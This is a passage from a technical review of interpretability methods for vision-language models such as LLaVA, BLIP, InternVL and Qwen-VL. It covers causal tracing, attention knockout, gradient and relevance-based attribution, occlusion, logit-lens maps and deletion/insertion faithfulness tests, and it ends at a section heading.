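Their case study used LLaVA-1.5-7B. They showed the model a picture of a garbage truck, and it answered "yes" both when they asked if the door was open and when they asked if it was closed. The relevancy scores for "open" and "closed" were higher on the text than on the image. With a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt, relevancy was mostly on the image, and the answer stayed the same however they worded the question. These are selected examples, but they suggest that relevancy scores could be used to flag answers where the model may be following the question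 instead of the picture.

To produce the causal explanation for the word "yellow", the tool takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention. It then uses the last layer's attention matrix to find which tokens remain related after accounting for the others, and connects those tokens in a graph. Starting from "yellow", it searches outward for a small set of tokens whose masking should change the answer.

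"Causal" is a strong word for this graph, because it is built entirely from attention in one layer. The 50 candidates could easily include an attention sink, and they would miss an important token with low attention. The team also recoloured the shirt in the image purple and green, and LLaVA's answer changed to match. This shows that the answer depends on the shirt's colour, but not that the graph contains the right tokens.

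Later tools made it easier to study more models. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts the output of any layer from 16 base models and works with various analysis methods.

### Restoring one state at a time

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching already used on language models, to BLIP. BLIP has a question encoder that reads the image and a decoder that generates the answer.

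They first ran BLIP normally on questions about colour. Then they ran it again with random noise applied to all 577 vectors from the image encoder, so that it got the answer wrong. Finally, they copied one state, the output of one layer at one token, from the clean run into the noisy run. Their measure is the share of the correct answer's lost probability that this brings back:

$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

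Across 200 questions, restoring a layer's output helped mainly in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and text separately until the end, or that the late layers may override what earlier ones contributed. Overriding seems at least as likely, since the layers after a restored one still receive input from the noisy image. The experiment can't show which image regions or attention heads matter, because the noise affected every patch and each restoration replaced a whole layer's output.

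Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added noise to all 576 of LLaVA's visual tokens, but restoring individual layers rarely recovered the answer. They therefore kept the image unchanged and altered the question instead. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" and checked which layers' original states would bring back the answer "Seattle".

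In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 mattered most, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the corresponding text-only model. Basu and colleagues then edited a single early MLP to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only 1.5%. Editing middle or later layers worked less well, which supports the tracing result. But only the words differed between the two runs, so the experiment is better evidence of where LLaVA works out what "this building" refers to than of how it uses the picture.

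They also measured how much each visual token contributes to the question by multiplying its attention weight by its projected value and summing over the heads. The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 visual tokens, in the first attention layer. They suspected that these tokens summarise the image but didn't test this.

### Removing objects and blocking attention

Neo and colleagues blanked out an object's visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, then checked the model's descriptions and asked it whether the object was present. For 100 images, they also asked specific questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of initially correct responses that became wrong.

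| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and surrounding ring (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest-scoring by integrated gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The average numbers for the object's tokens come from the description and yes-or-no tests. Integrated gradients scores inputs by following gradients from a baseline to the real input. Removing the tokens it selected hurt the model's performance less than removing the object and its surroundings, even when it selected more tokens. The choice of images favours this result somewhat, because Neo and colleagues kept only those in which hiding the object with noise made the model miss it. This excluded images in which the model could infer the object from its surroundings.

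They also applied the logit lens at the visual positions. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the positions on an object decoded to the object's name. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. The language model seems to move some visual tokens towards readable words, though most positions on an object don't decode to its name.

The next experiment used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to the object's tokens and the surrounding ring. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 left performance at 82% of its original level, and blocking it in every layer left performance at 67%. So the final position takes some information directly from the object, but much must also arrive by another route, for instance through the words of the question.

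Neo and colleagues doubted Basu and colleagues' idea that the late visual tokens hold a summary of the image. When they stopped the last row of visual tokens from attending to the others, performance didn't change. This doesn't rule the idea out, because Basu and colleagues saw the largest contributions in the first attention layer, before the language model has mixed the visual tokens. Any summary there would have to come from the image encoder, which the intervention did not affect. The results in the table are better evidence against the idea. Replacing a small object's tokens and the ring of tokens around them made the model miss the object in 51% to 87% of cases, although most of the late tokens would usually still have been in place.

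### Does the answer come through the question?

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how image information reaches the answer through the question in four LLaVA models. They blocked attention between groups of tokens in nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. Their main results are for the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, on questions of six types that the model had answered correctly.

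Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question positions lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4, and by about 21% around layer 10 on four of the six question types. Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches covering objects in the question from the other patches. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the object patches for most of the later one. They think the model first adds general information about the scene to the question positions, then the relevant details. In the middle layers, the result moves from the question positions to the final position. The logit lens showed the answer appearing there in lower case first and being capitalized later.

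Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct flow from the image to the final position, which seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues' results. The difference may come from the questions they used. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions name the possible answers ("wood or metal?") or need only a yes or no, so the model can compare the image with the options at the question's own tokens. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA to name something that the question didn't mention. Zhang and colleagues did see a slight direct flow for their open-ended attribute questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

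A later study, *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), describes a similar shift from visual to textual information in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Information about the answer available only from the image declined through the layers, while information available only from the text rose in the late layers.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, using the prompt "describe the image". They had a language model compare the objects in each new description with those in the original and compute an F1 score, which combines how many original objects remain with how many new ones appear. The language model's judgments are noisy, so a score of about 0.8 means the description is effectively unchanged.

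Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated tokens from attending directly to the image in every layer, and the average F1 over 80 COCO images was still 0.4. The descriptions kept the main objects but lost details, such as a bagel under a pigeon. The prompt doesn't mention any of these objects, so its tokens must have been carrying visual information. When the researchers instead blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the image, F1 fell to zero.

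The score of zero probably overstates how much of the visual content passes through the prompt. The model produces its first word at the last prompt position, which had no access to the image in this test. Some outputs were apologies or refusals, and once a model has begun with "I'm sorry", it may continue the refusal even though the later words have access to the image. The score of 0.4 is more informative because the model still wrote descriptions.

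The model got most of the information it needed from the image in layers 20 to 40 of its 80. When it could access the image only in those layers, its F1 was 0.75 to 0.81, close to the original. Attention from the words for an object also located it best in layers 30 to 40, where it peaked on the object or within one token of it for 72.8% of objects, compared with 9.7% in the first ten layers.

Zhang and colleagues found their largest effect in the earliest layers, whereas Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking those layers did little harm. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures. A 60% fall in an answer's probability can still leave it the most probable answer. Neither experiment can show which heads carry the information, because each blocks all the heads in a layer together.

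### Was component-level analysis new in 2025?

The table organizes this work by the smallest unit each kind of evidence was about. "Probe" includes the logit lens and recordings of neurons' responses.

| Unit | Attention | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Kaduri and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Palit and colleagues; Basu and colleagues; Kaduri and colleagues |
| Head | Aflalo and colleagues; Ben Melech Stan and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | None of these studies |
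| Neuron | Does not apply | Goh and colleagues | Schwettmann and colleagues |
| Patch or larger region | Ben Melech Stan and colleagues | Neo and colleagues | Parcalabescu and Frank; Neo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap in research on attention heads by ablating many heads together. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is "the first example of interpretability in individual component-level and pixel-level analysis" of large VLMs that goes beyond attention weights.

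In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues divided CLIP's image representation among layers, heads and patches. CLIP is a contrastive model, however, and Kim and colleagues' claim was about models that generate answers. Taken literally, that claim is still wrong, because Yu and Ananiadou's 2024 study did the kind of analysis it describes. The study scored both heads and visual tokens in LLaVA by how much they raised the log-probability of the answer.

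The claim is even weaker for the image side. Neo and colleagues had scored LLaVA's visual tokens with integrated gradients in 2024, and Basu and colleagues had weighted attention by the values. "Pixel-level" also overstates the resolution, because Kim and colleagues score visual tokens, not pixels.

Kim and colleagues' method seems to add something to Yu and Ananiadou's earlier work on LLaVA. Yu and Ananiadou's score measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer. Kim and colleagues estimate each head's effect from many runs with different groups of heads ablated, which can include indirect effects through later heads. They then test whether the highest-scoring heads can restore the answer on their own.

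## How can an answer be traced to regions of the image?

Region attribution starts from one output token, such as the "brown" in LLaVA's answer about the dog, and gives each part of the image a score for that token. The four main ways to compute the scores are taking gradients, passing relevance back through the layers, hiding parts of the image, and decoding the visual tokens through the output layer. These methods measure different things, so their scores for the same token can disagree even when computed correctly.

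Before tracing an answer to regions, it helps to check that the answer depends on the image at all. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) blurred whole images and recomputed the probability of each model's original answer. On MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP struggles to tell apart, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability. A heat map for such an answer can look as vivid as any other, even though it divides only a small effect among the regions.

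### Gradients

The plain gradient measures how much the logit $y$ of "brown" would change if one input value $x_i$ changed slightly. That value can be a pixel's colour or one entry in a visual token's vector. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every input. Analysts often multiply each gradient by its input value and sum the products within each pixel or token.

However, a gradient describes only the slope at the actual image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. As $x$ rises from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and $x$ gets no credit for the change. The gradient could similarly be near zero when a model has more than enough evidence for "brown".

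Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. (This is different from the completeness of a set of components.) In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over steps, and comparing the total attribution with $F(x) - F(x')$ is a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of this difference. Each step needs its own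 forward and backward pass.

Integrated gradients depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black image as the baseline, $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero however much the model relied on them. A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for a question about the colour of a black dog. A baseline should also give the answer a score near zero, but a language model can often predict the answer from the question alone. In that case, integrated gradients explain only how much the image raises the score above its baseline value.

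Grad-CAM, originally a method for convolutional networks, gives coarser maps. It averages the gradient of each feature $k$ over all $n$ positions and uses the averages to weight the features $A_{p,k}$ at each position $p$:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{p,k}}, \qquad \text{map}_p = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A_{p,k}\Big)$$

For VLMs, "Grad-CAM" refers to more than one calculation, so scores reported under that name in two papers may describe different methods. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) applies Grad-CAM to the heads of the last attention layer. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the final vectors at the visual positions. In the second case, the weights are the chosen word's entries in the output matrix,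 so the method needs no backward pass and amounts to decoding the visual tokens.

Gradients also tend to be noisy in deep models. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, says that many gradient maps look speckled because gradients fluctuate strongly from layer to layer.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with attention. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

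$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{j}} \odot A^{j}\right)$$

The gradient measures how attention to each patch affects the answer, which an attention map leaves out. In the earlier example, a head attended to the wall, the dog's back and the white pillow. If that head writes straight to the output, the gradient for each attention weight is that patch's value projection, so multiplying the two gives the same contributions as before, 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10. The dog's back now scores ten times as much as the wall. The method sets the pillow's negative contribution to zero, so the map can't show evidence against "brown".

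To follow information through several layers, the method keeps a matrix $R$ of how relevant each position is to every other. It starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This method is similar to attention rollout, but it weights heads and positions by their effect on the chosen word. LLaVA puts the image and the text in one sequence, so this rule is enough, and the last position's row of $R$ gives the scores of the visual tokens.

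Models such as LXMERT keep the image and the text in separate sequences and connect them with cross-attention, in which one sequence reads from the other. They need separate matrices for text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The first two start as identity matrices and the others at zero. When the text reads the image, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

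The bars on $R$ mean that the relevance accumulated so far has been rescaled to count as much as each token's relevance to itself. The left-hand update accounts for information that patches had already exchanged before the text tokens attended to them, and the right-hand update accounts for text information that the image tokens had already absorbed. Later self-attention within the text spreads image information between words, so it also adds $\bar{A}R^{ti}$ to $R^{ti}$.

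Each map requires one forward and one backward pass. In timings from *AnswerMap*, this took 0.18 seconds per map on a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.07 for an attention map, and the gradients needed up to 47% more memory. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention doesn't return the attention weights, so the analyst also has to switch to a slower version.

Shen reports that relevance can degrade into noise in the much deeper networks of current VLMs. The method still seems better than raw attention. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on text in photographs, removing the regions the method ranked highest changed 36.8% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers, about twice as many as removing the regions that received the most attention.

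Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, trying to keep the total constant. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

With attention weights held fixed, the rule would divide the total of 0.56 for the head above into 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, keeping the pillow's share negative.

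However, a transformer computes its attention weights from the input by applying a softmax to products of queries and keys, and the linear rule doesn't cover these operations. A variant called CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for the softmax and for products, so some relevance also reaches the queries and keys. In the dog question, it can therefore assign relevance to the information that made the head attend to the dog's patches, as well as to the colour the head copied from them. AttnLRP takes a single modified backward pass.

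Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This is a weakness if the aim is only to explain how outputs depend on inputs. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer, since the two networks compute the function in different ways.

AttnLRP did poorly when Li and colleagues compared maps for object words in Qwen2-VL-2B's captions with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Its overlap with the outlines (intersection divided by union) was 9.9%, compared with 8.2% for attention and 21.2% for decoding the final visual vectors. AttnLRP maps therefore don't fill the object's outline, but they could still correctly show what the model used, since a dog's head may be enough for it to produce the word "dog".

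### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion replaces one region at a time with grey or another filler and measures how far the answer's probability falls. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works on models whose weights are private. However, it takes many runs, 577 for LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid. *AnswerMap* reports 1.8 seconds for the 65 runs of an 8 × 8 grid on a 4-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 577 runs would take about 16 seconds.

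The effect of hiding a region depends on whether it is hidden before or after the encoder. Greying out pixels removes their content before the encoder can spread it to other tokens. Replacing a visual token after the encoder leaves any content that has already spread to neighbouring tokens, which is why Neo and colleagues had to blank out a ring of tokens around each object. A grey square can also lower the score just by looking unnatural.

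Occlusion tests whether a region is necessary given the rest of the picture, so it misses duplicated evidence. Suppose a picture shows the same brown dog twice, in regions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and either one is enough for the answer. The output can be written as $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, where each $x$ is 1 when its region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Hiding one dog leaves the output at 1, so both regions score zero, and their plain gradients are also zero. Integrated gradients, however, give each dog 0.5. Similar redundancy between InternVL's thumbnail and detailed tiles masked the importance of each.

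RISE (2018) hides many regions at once. It runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which it was visible. If each dog is visible in half the copies, independently of the other, each dog scores 1. But a patch of wall still scores 0.75, because at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the copies. RISE maps can therefore give high scores to regions that don't affect the answer. At the same speed as before, the 4,000 to 8,000 runs that *AnswerMap* cites would take about two to four minutes per map.

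Shapley values, which Parcalabescu and Frank used to compare the image with the text, also give each dog 0.5. However, they don't always agree with integrated gradients. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and an experiment seems unlikely to settle it.

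One way to estimate Shapley values is to add the regions one at a time in a random order, measure how much each changes the output, and average those changes over many orders. A single order for LLaVA's 576 patches takes 577 runs. PixelSHAP, as Shen describes it, uses segmented regions instead. This greatly reduces the calculation, since ten segments have only 1,024 possible combinations, but each segment gets a single score. If the whole dog is one segment, the map can't show whether its head mattered more than its back.

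More runs of the model don't always give a much better map. Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how much confidence CLIP lost. The loss was 1.12 for RISE, 1.63 for Chefer and colleagues' method, 1.94 for a Shapley approximation and 4.96 for Grad-CAM. On a second measure, the rise in confidence after low-scoring regions were removed, Chefer and colleagues' method did slightly better than RISE with a tiny fraction of the computation.

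Another approach is to search for the best region directly. Xing and colleagues optimise a mask $M$ that keeps a pixel of the image $I$ where it is 1 and substitutes the blurred image $\tilde{I}$ where it is 0:

$$\min_M\; f\big(I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1 - M)\big) - f\big(I \odot (1 - M) + \tilde{I} \odot M\big) + g(M)$$

For a single token, $f$ is its log-probability. The first term is low when blurring the chosen region makes the answer unlikely, and the second $f$ is high when that region alone is enough to produce the answer. The penalty $g(M)$ keeps the region small and smooth. In the two-dog example, blurring only one dog would leave the first term high, so the search favors covering both.

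This requires access to gradients and takes an average of 7.4 seconds per sample. Using separate masks for the two goals gave slightly better scores but took 19.1 seconds. The search can also stop at a mask that is only locally optimal, so Xing and colleagues start with an easier version of the problem and gradually make it harder.

One of their examples shows how a region map can help explain a mistake. LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model that reads images at several resolutions, wrongly called a flower yellow. The region map marked the pistil at the flower's centre, not the petals, which suggests that the model named the colour of the wrong part.

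The optimised masks also did well on the insertion test, scoring 0.811 on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.441 for Grad-CAM and 0.418 for Chefer and colleagues' method. Some of that lead arises because the search optimises almost the same thing that the test measures. An extension of integrated gradients that also integrates through internal layers scored 0.805 without such a search. With LLaVA-OneVision, though, it scored only 0.551, compared with 0.778 for the masks, so a method that works well on one model may not work well on another.

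### Decoding the visual tokens

A logit-lens map applies the logit lens to the vector $h_s^l$ at each visual position $s$ and records the probability of a chosen word $v$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix:

$$\text{map}_s = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_s^l\big)_v$$

One forward pass gives a map for every word in the vocabulary, including words that the model never generated.

These maps take little compute, but they show what a visual token encodes, not necessarily what the model used. Because the question can't affect LLaVA's visual tokens, the map for "brown" is the same whatever the user asks. Maps from the final layer are also computed from vectors that no later layer reads, so replacing all of those vectors with noise would not change the answer.

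The map for a word can also light up when the object isn't there. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied this in CLIP-type models, where asking for "cat" can highlight a dog. Their explanation is that the text vectors for the two words point in partly the same direction. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, then

$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos(\theta)\,V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

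where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average cosine was 0.59. At that value, the "cat" map contains more than half of the "dog" map, plus a remainder that may or may not cancel it. The linear assumption is only approximate for methods that discard negative values, such as Chefer and colleagues'. Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing from the "cat" vector whatever it shares with words like "dog" before drawing the map. In a generative model's logit-lens map, the softmax should help somewhat, because "dog" competes with "cat" for probability.

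Li and colleagues found another kind of contamination in generated captions. When Qwen2-VL-2B wrote "fork" after "plate", the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Their Token Activation Map tries to remove this in four steps:

1. Multiply each final visual vector by the output weights for the chosen word, and set negative results to zero. Do the same for every earlier word in the prompt and the answer.
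2. Average the earlier words' maps, giving more weight to words that are more closely related to the chosen one. Leave out earlier copies of the same word.
3. Scale this average to fit the chosen word's map as closely as possible, then subtract it.
4. Clean up isolated bright spots with a filter that sorts each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and gives the most weight to its middle values.

Suppose the "fork" map has a value of 3 on the fork and 4 on the plate, and the average map of the earlier words has 1 and 4. The best-fitting scale for the average map is (3 × 1 + 4 × 4) / (1² + 4²) ≈ 1.12. Subtracting the scaled average map from the "fork" map leaves about 1.9 on the fork and −0.5 on the plate, and the method sets the negative value to zero.

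On COCO captions, the subtraction and the filter together raised the overlap with object outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. The subtraction alone raised it to 22.4%, and the filter alone to 24.8%. The subtraction helped more with words such as "is" and "the", whose maps should be mostly empty.

The subtraction step is called estimated causal inference, but it involves no intervention on the model. It could also remove real evidence. If the plate made Qwen more likely to generate the word "fork", the plate is part of the evidence, and a map of the fork alone would be wrong. Measuring overlap with the object's outline would still reward that map. Li and colleagues chose this measure because masking an image changes the text that the model generates, which makes comparisons difficult. Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding the original answer back to the model with the altered image and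 measuring how probable the answer's tokens still are.

Logit Lens Loss changes the model so that its maps improve. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* adds a term to ordinary training for images in which people have drawn boxes around objects. For a word $v$, with $P'$ the visual tokens inside the box and $P$ all the visual tokens, the term is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid h_s) - \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

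One training method teaches the final vectors inside a cat's bounding box to predict "cat" and those outside it not to. On RefCOCO, the overlap between thresholded maps and object masks rose from 61.2% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data to 67.8% with this method in LLaVA-1.5, and from 65.1% to 71.2% in Qwen2.5-VL.

According to the paper, logit-lens maps often work badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Its example images support this, but its measurements are less clear, because the Qwen maps scored higher than the LLaVA maps before any fine-tuning (63.2% versus 59.4%).

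The paper also describes the improved maps as more faithful, but it tests them by comparing them with human annotations. These tests show that the visual tokens identify the right objects in the right places, not that the answers depend on those tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects reached 93.9%, compared with 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is some indirect evidence that the training affects more than the maps. A map from the retrained model explains that model's answers, not the original model's.

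### Getting from visual tokens back to pixels

Several of these methods score visual tokens, so interpreting the scores requires knowing which part of the photograph each token covers. For LLaVA-1.5, this means undoing the resizing and the padding or cropping. If a photograph is 1,344 pixels wide and 1,008 high, padding adds 168 rows of pixels at both the top and the bottom to make it square. Resizing then shrinks each side by a factor of four, so each 14-pixel patch covers a 56 × 56 square of the original. The top three and bottom three rows of patches contain only padding, which leaves 432 tokens for the photograph. If the software crops instead, each patch covers 42 × 42 pixels of the original, but the model never receives the outer 168 pixels on the left and right, so those areas can't be scored.

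Pooling discards detail. Gemma 3 averages 16 patch vectors into each image token, so the gradient is the same for all 16, one sixteenth of the gradient for their average. Multiplying it by each patch's own vector gives 16 different scores, but these don't cleanly separate what was in each patch because the encoder has already mixed information across patches.

Tiling requires combining scores from different scales. InternVL uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each of which becomes 16 × 16 tokens. A photograph of 1,344 × 896 pixels fills six tiles, and each tile token covers 28 × 28 pixels. The thumbnail shrinks the whole photograph to a single tile, so each thumbnail token covers 84 × 56 pixels, the area of six tile tokens. If the scores are contributions that add up, one can divide a thumbnail token's score among the six tile tokens for the same area and add each share to that token's own score.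 This doesn't work for scores from hiding one token at a time, because the two views duplicate each other. For those scores, it is better to hide the region in the photograph itself, before the model divides it into tiles.

In models with dynamic resolution, such as Qwen2-VL, the number of image tokens depends on the size of the image. Each Qwen2-VL token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so an image of 1,120 × 840 pixels gives a grid of 40 × 30. At half that width and height, the grid is 20 × 15, and each token covers four times as much of the scene. Maps from images of different sizes therefore need to be converted to common coordinates before they are averaged.

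Methods that alter the input image don't need to map their results back to pixels. Xing and colleagues apply one mask to the image before any processing and rewrite the cropping step so that gradients can pass through it. The same mask then reaches every tile and, in models with several encoders, every encoder. *AnswerMap* also works directly in pixels, showing the model one strip of the image at a time.

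Token scores can at best locate the evidence in or near a particular cell, because the encoder spreads information to neighbouring tokens. In the padded photograph above, that is enough to tell a dog's head from its back, but not to pick out an eye 20 pixels wide. The size of the hidden region limits the resolution of occlusion, and the smoothness penalty partly determines the resolution of an optimised mask. Gradients give every pixel its own value, but differences between neighbouring pixels are hard to confirm because hiding a single pixel rarely changes an answer.

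The table compares the methods for a single output token. "Weights" means access to the model's internals, and "outputs" means access only to its probabilities.

| Method | Access | Passes | Unit | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel or visual token | A small change here would change the output |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20–300 forward and backward | Pixel or visual token | A large share of the change from the baseline |
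| Chefer and colleagues | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Visual token | Attention from here supported the word |
| AttnLRP | Weights | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Visual token | A large share of the output under the method's rules |
| Occlusion | Outputs | 1 per region, plus 1 (577 for a 24 × 24 grid) | Patch or larger cell | The answer needs this region, given the rest |
| RISE | Outputs | 4,000–8,000 forward | Pixel, blurred by the size of the masks | The output is higher on average when this is visible |
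| PixelSHAP | Outputs | Grows with the number of segments | Segmented region | Adding this raises the output on average |
| Optimised mask | Weights | Many forward and backward (7.4 seconds) | Smooth region of pixels | Hiding this harms the answer, and showing it alone restores it |
| Logit-lens map | Weights | 1 forward | Visual token | The token's vector encodes the word |
| Token Activation Map | Weights | 1 forward | Visual token, after filtering | The vector encodes the word more than related earlier words |

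## How can one tell whether a heat map is faithful to the model?

A heat map can be convincing and still misrepresent the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). A heat map's overlap with a hand-drawn outline measures only plausibility. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when explanations have legal consequences.

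Plausibility and faithfulness differ most clearly when the model is wrong. Shen asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which sex used the restroom in a photograph. The correct answer was "male", because the room had urinals, but the model called it unisex. Shen's map was brightest on the sinks, whereas a person would have marked the urinals. If the model did rely on the sinks, the map is faithful, yet it would score badly against human marks. The written answer mentioned the urinals as well as the sinks, so the map may not show everything the model relied on. Covering the sinks and asking again would be a better test than comparing the map with human marks.

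A faithful map of a correct answer can also look wrong. Shen asked what type of tennis court a picture showed. People had looked mainly at the player, but the map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, which are better evidence for the model's answer, "clay".

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) proposed two tests that need no human marks. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the regions of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
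2. Replace the top region with a filler, such as grey, and run the model again.
3. Record the probability of the original answer.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left, plot the probabilities, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the answer's score dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from the filler image and restores the top regions first, so a large area is good.

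Suppose an image has four equal regions and LLaVA gives "brown" a probability of 0.9. One map ranks the two halves of the dog first, and deleting the regions in that order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the curve of probability against the fraction of the image deleted is 0.325. Another map ranks the wall and the pillow first, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and an area of 0.675. The first map does better because its area is smaller.

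For models that write text, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, keep the words before the target word fixed and measure the target's log-probability $s$. Let $M_q$ be 1 on the top fraction $q$ of the image $I$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $B$ be the filler image:

$$\Delta_{\text{del}}(q) = s(I) - s\big((1-M_q)\odot I + M_q \odot B\big)$$

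$$\Delta_{\text{ins}}(q) = s\big(M_q\odot I + (1-M_q)\odot B\big) - s(B)$$

Their results suggest that the Token Activation Map's subtraction and filter together do more good than harm on average, though these steps could still remove real evidence in particular cases. In InternVL2.5-2B, deleting the top 10% of the image according to the Token Activation Map lowered the log-probability by 0.758, which roughly halves the probability, while deleting the top 10% according to plain decoding lowered it by only 0.164. The Token Activation Map also beat plain decoding in the three other models.

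Deletion and insertion can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that sharp maps do better on deletion because they make the score drop quickly, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore useful secondary information. It prefers deletion because the images produced by the first deletions stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from any real photograph.

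Even a good score doesn't show that a method traced the model's computation. Shen ran the insertion and deletion tests on maps that people had drawn without access to the model. With up to 30% of the image restored, the normalised insertion score was 0.502 for the human maps, 0.424 for Shen's own method and 0.249 for raw attention. The human maps also had the best deletion scores. They marked the regions that mattered to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, probably because the model and the people usually needed the same evidence.

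### What can distort the tests

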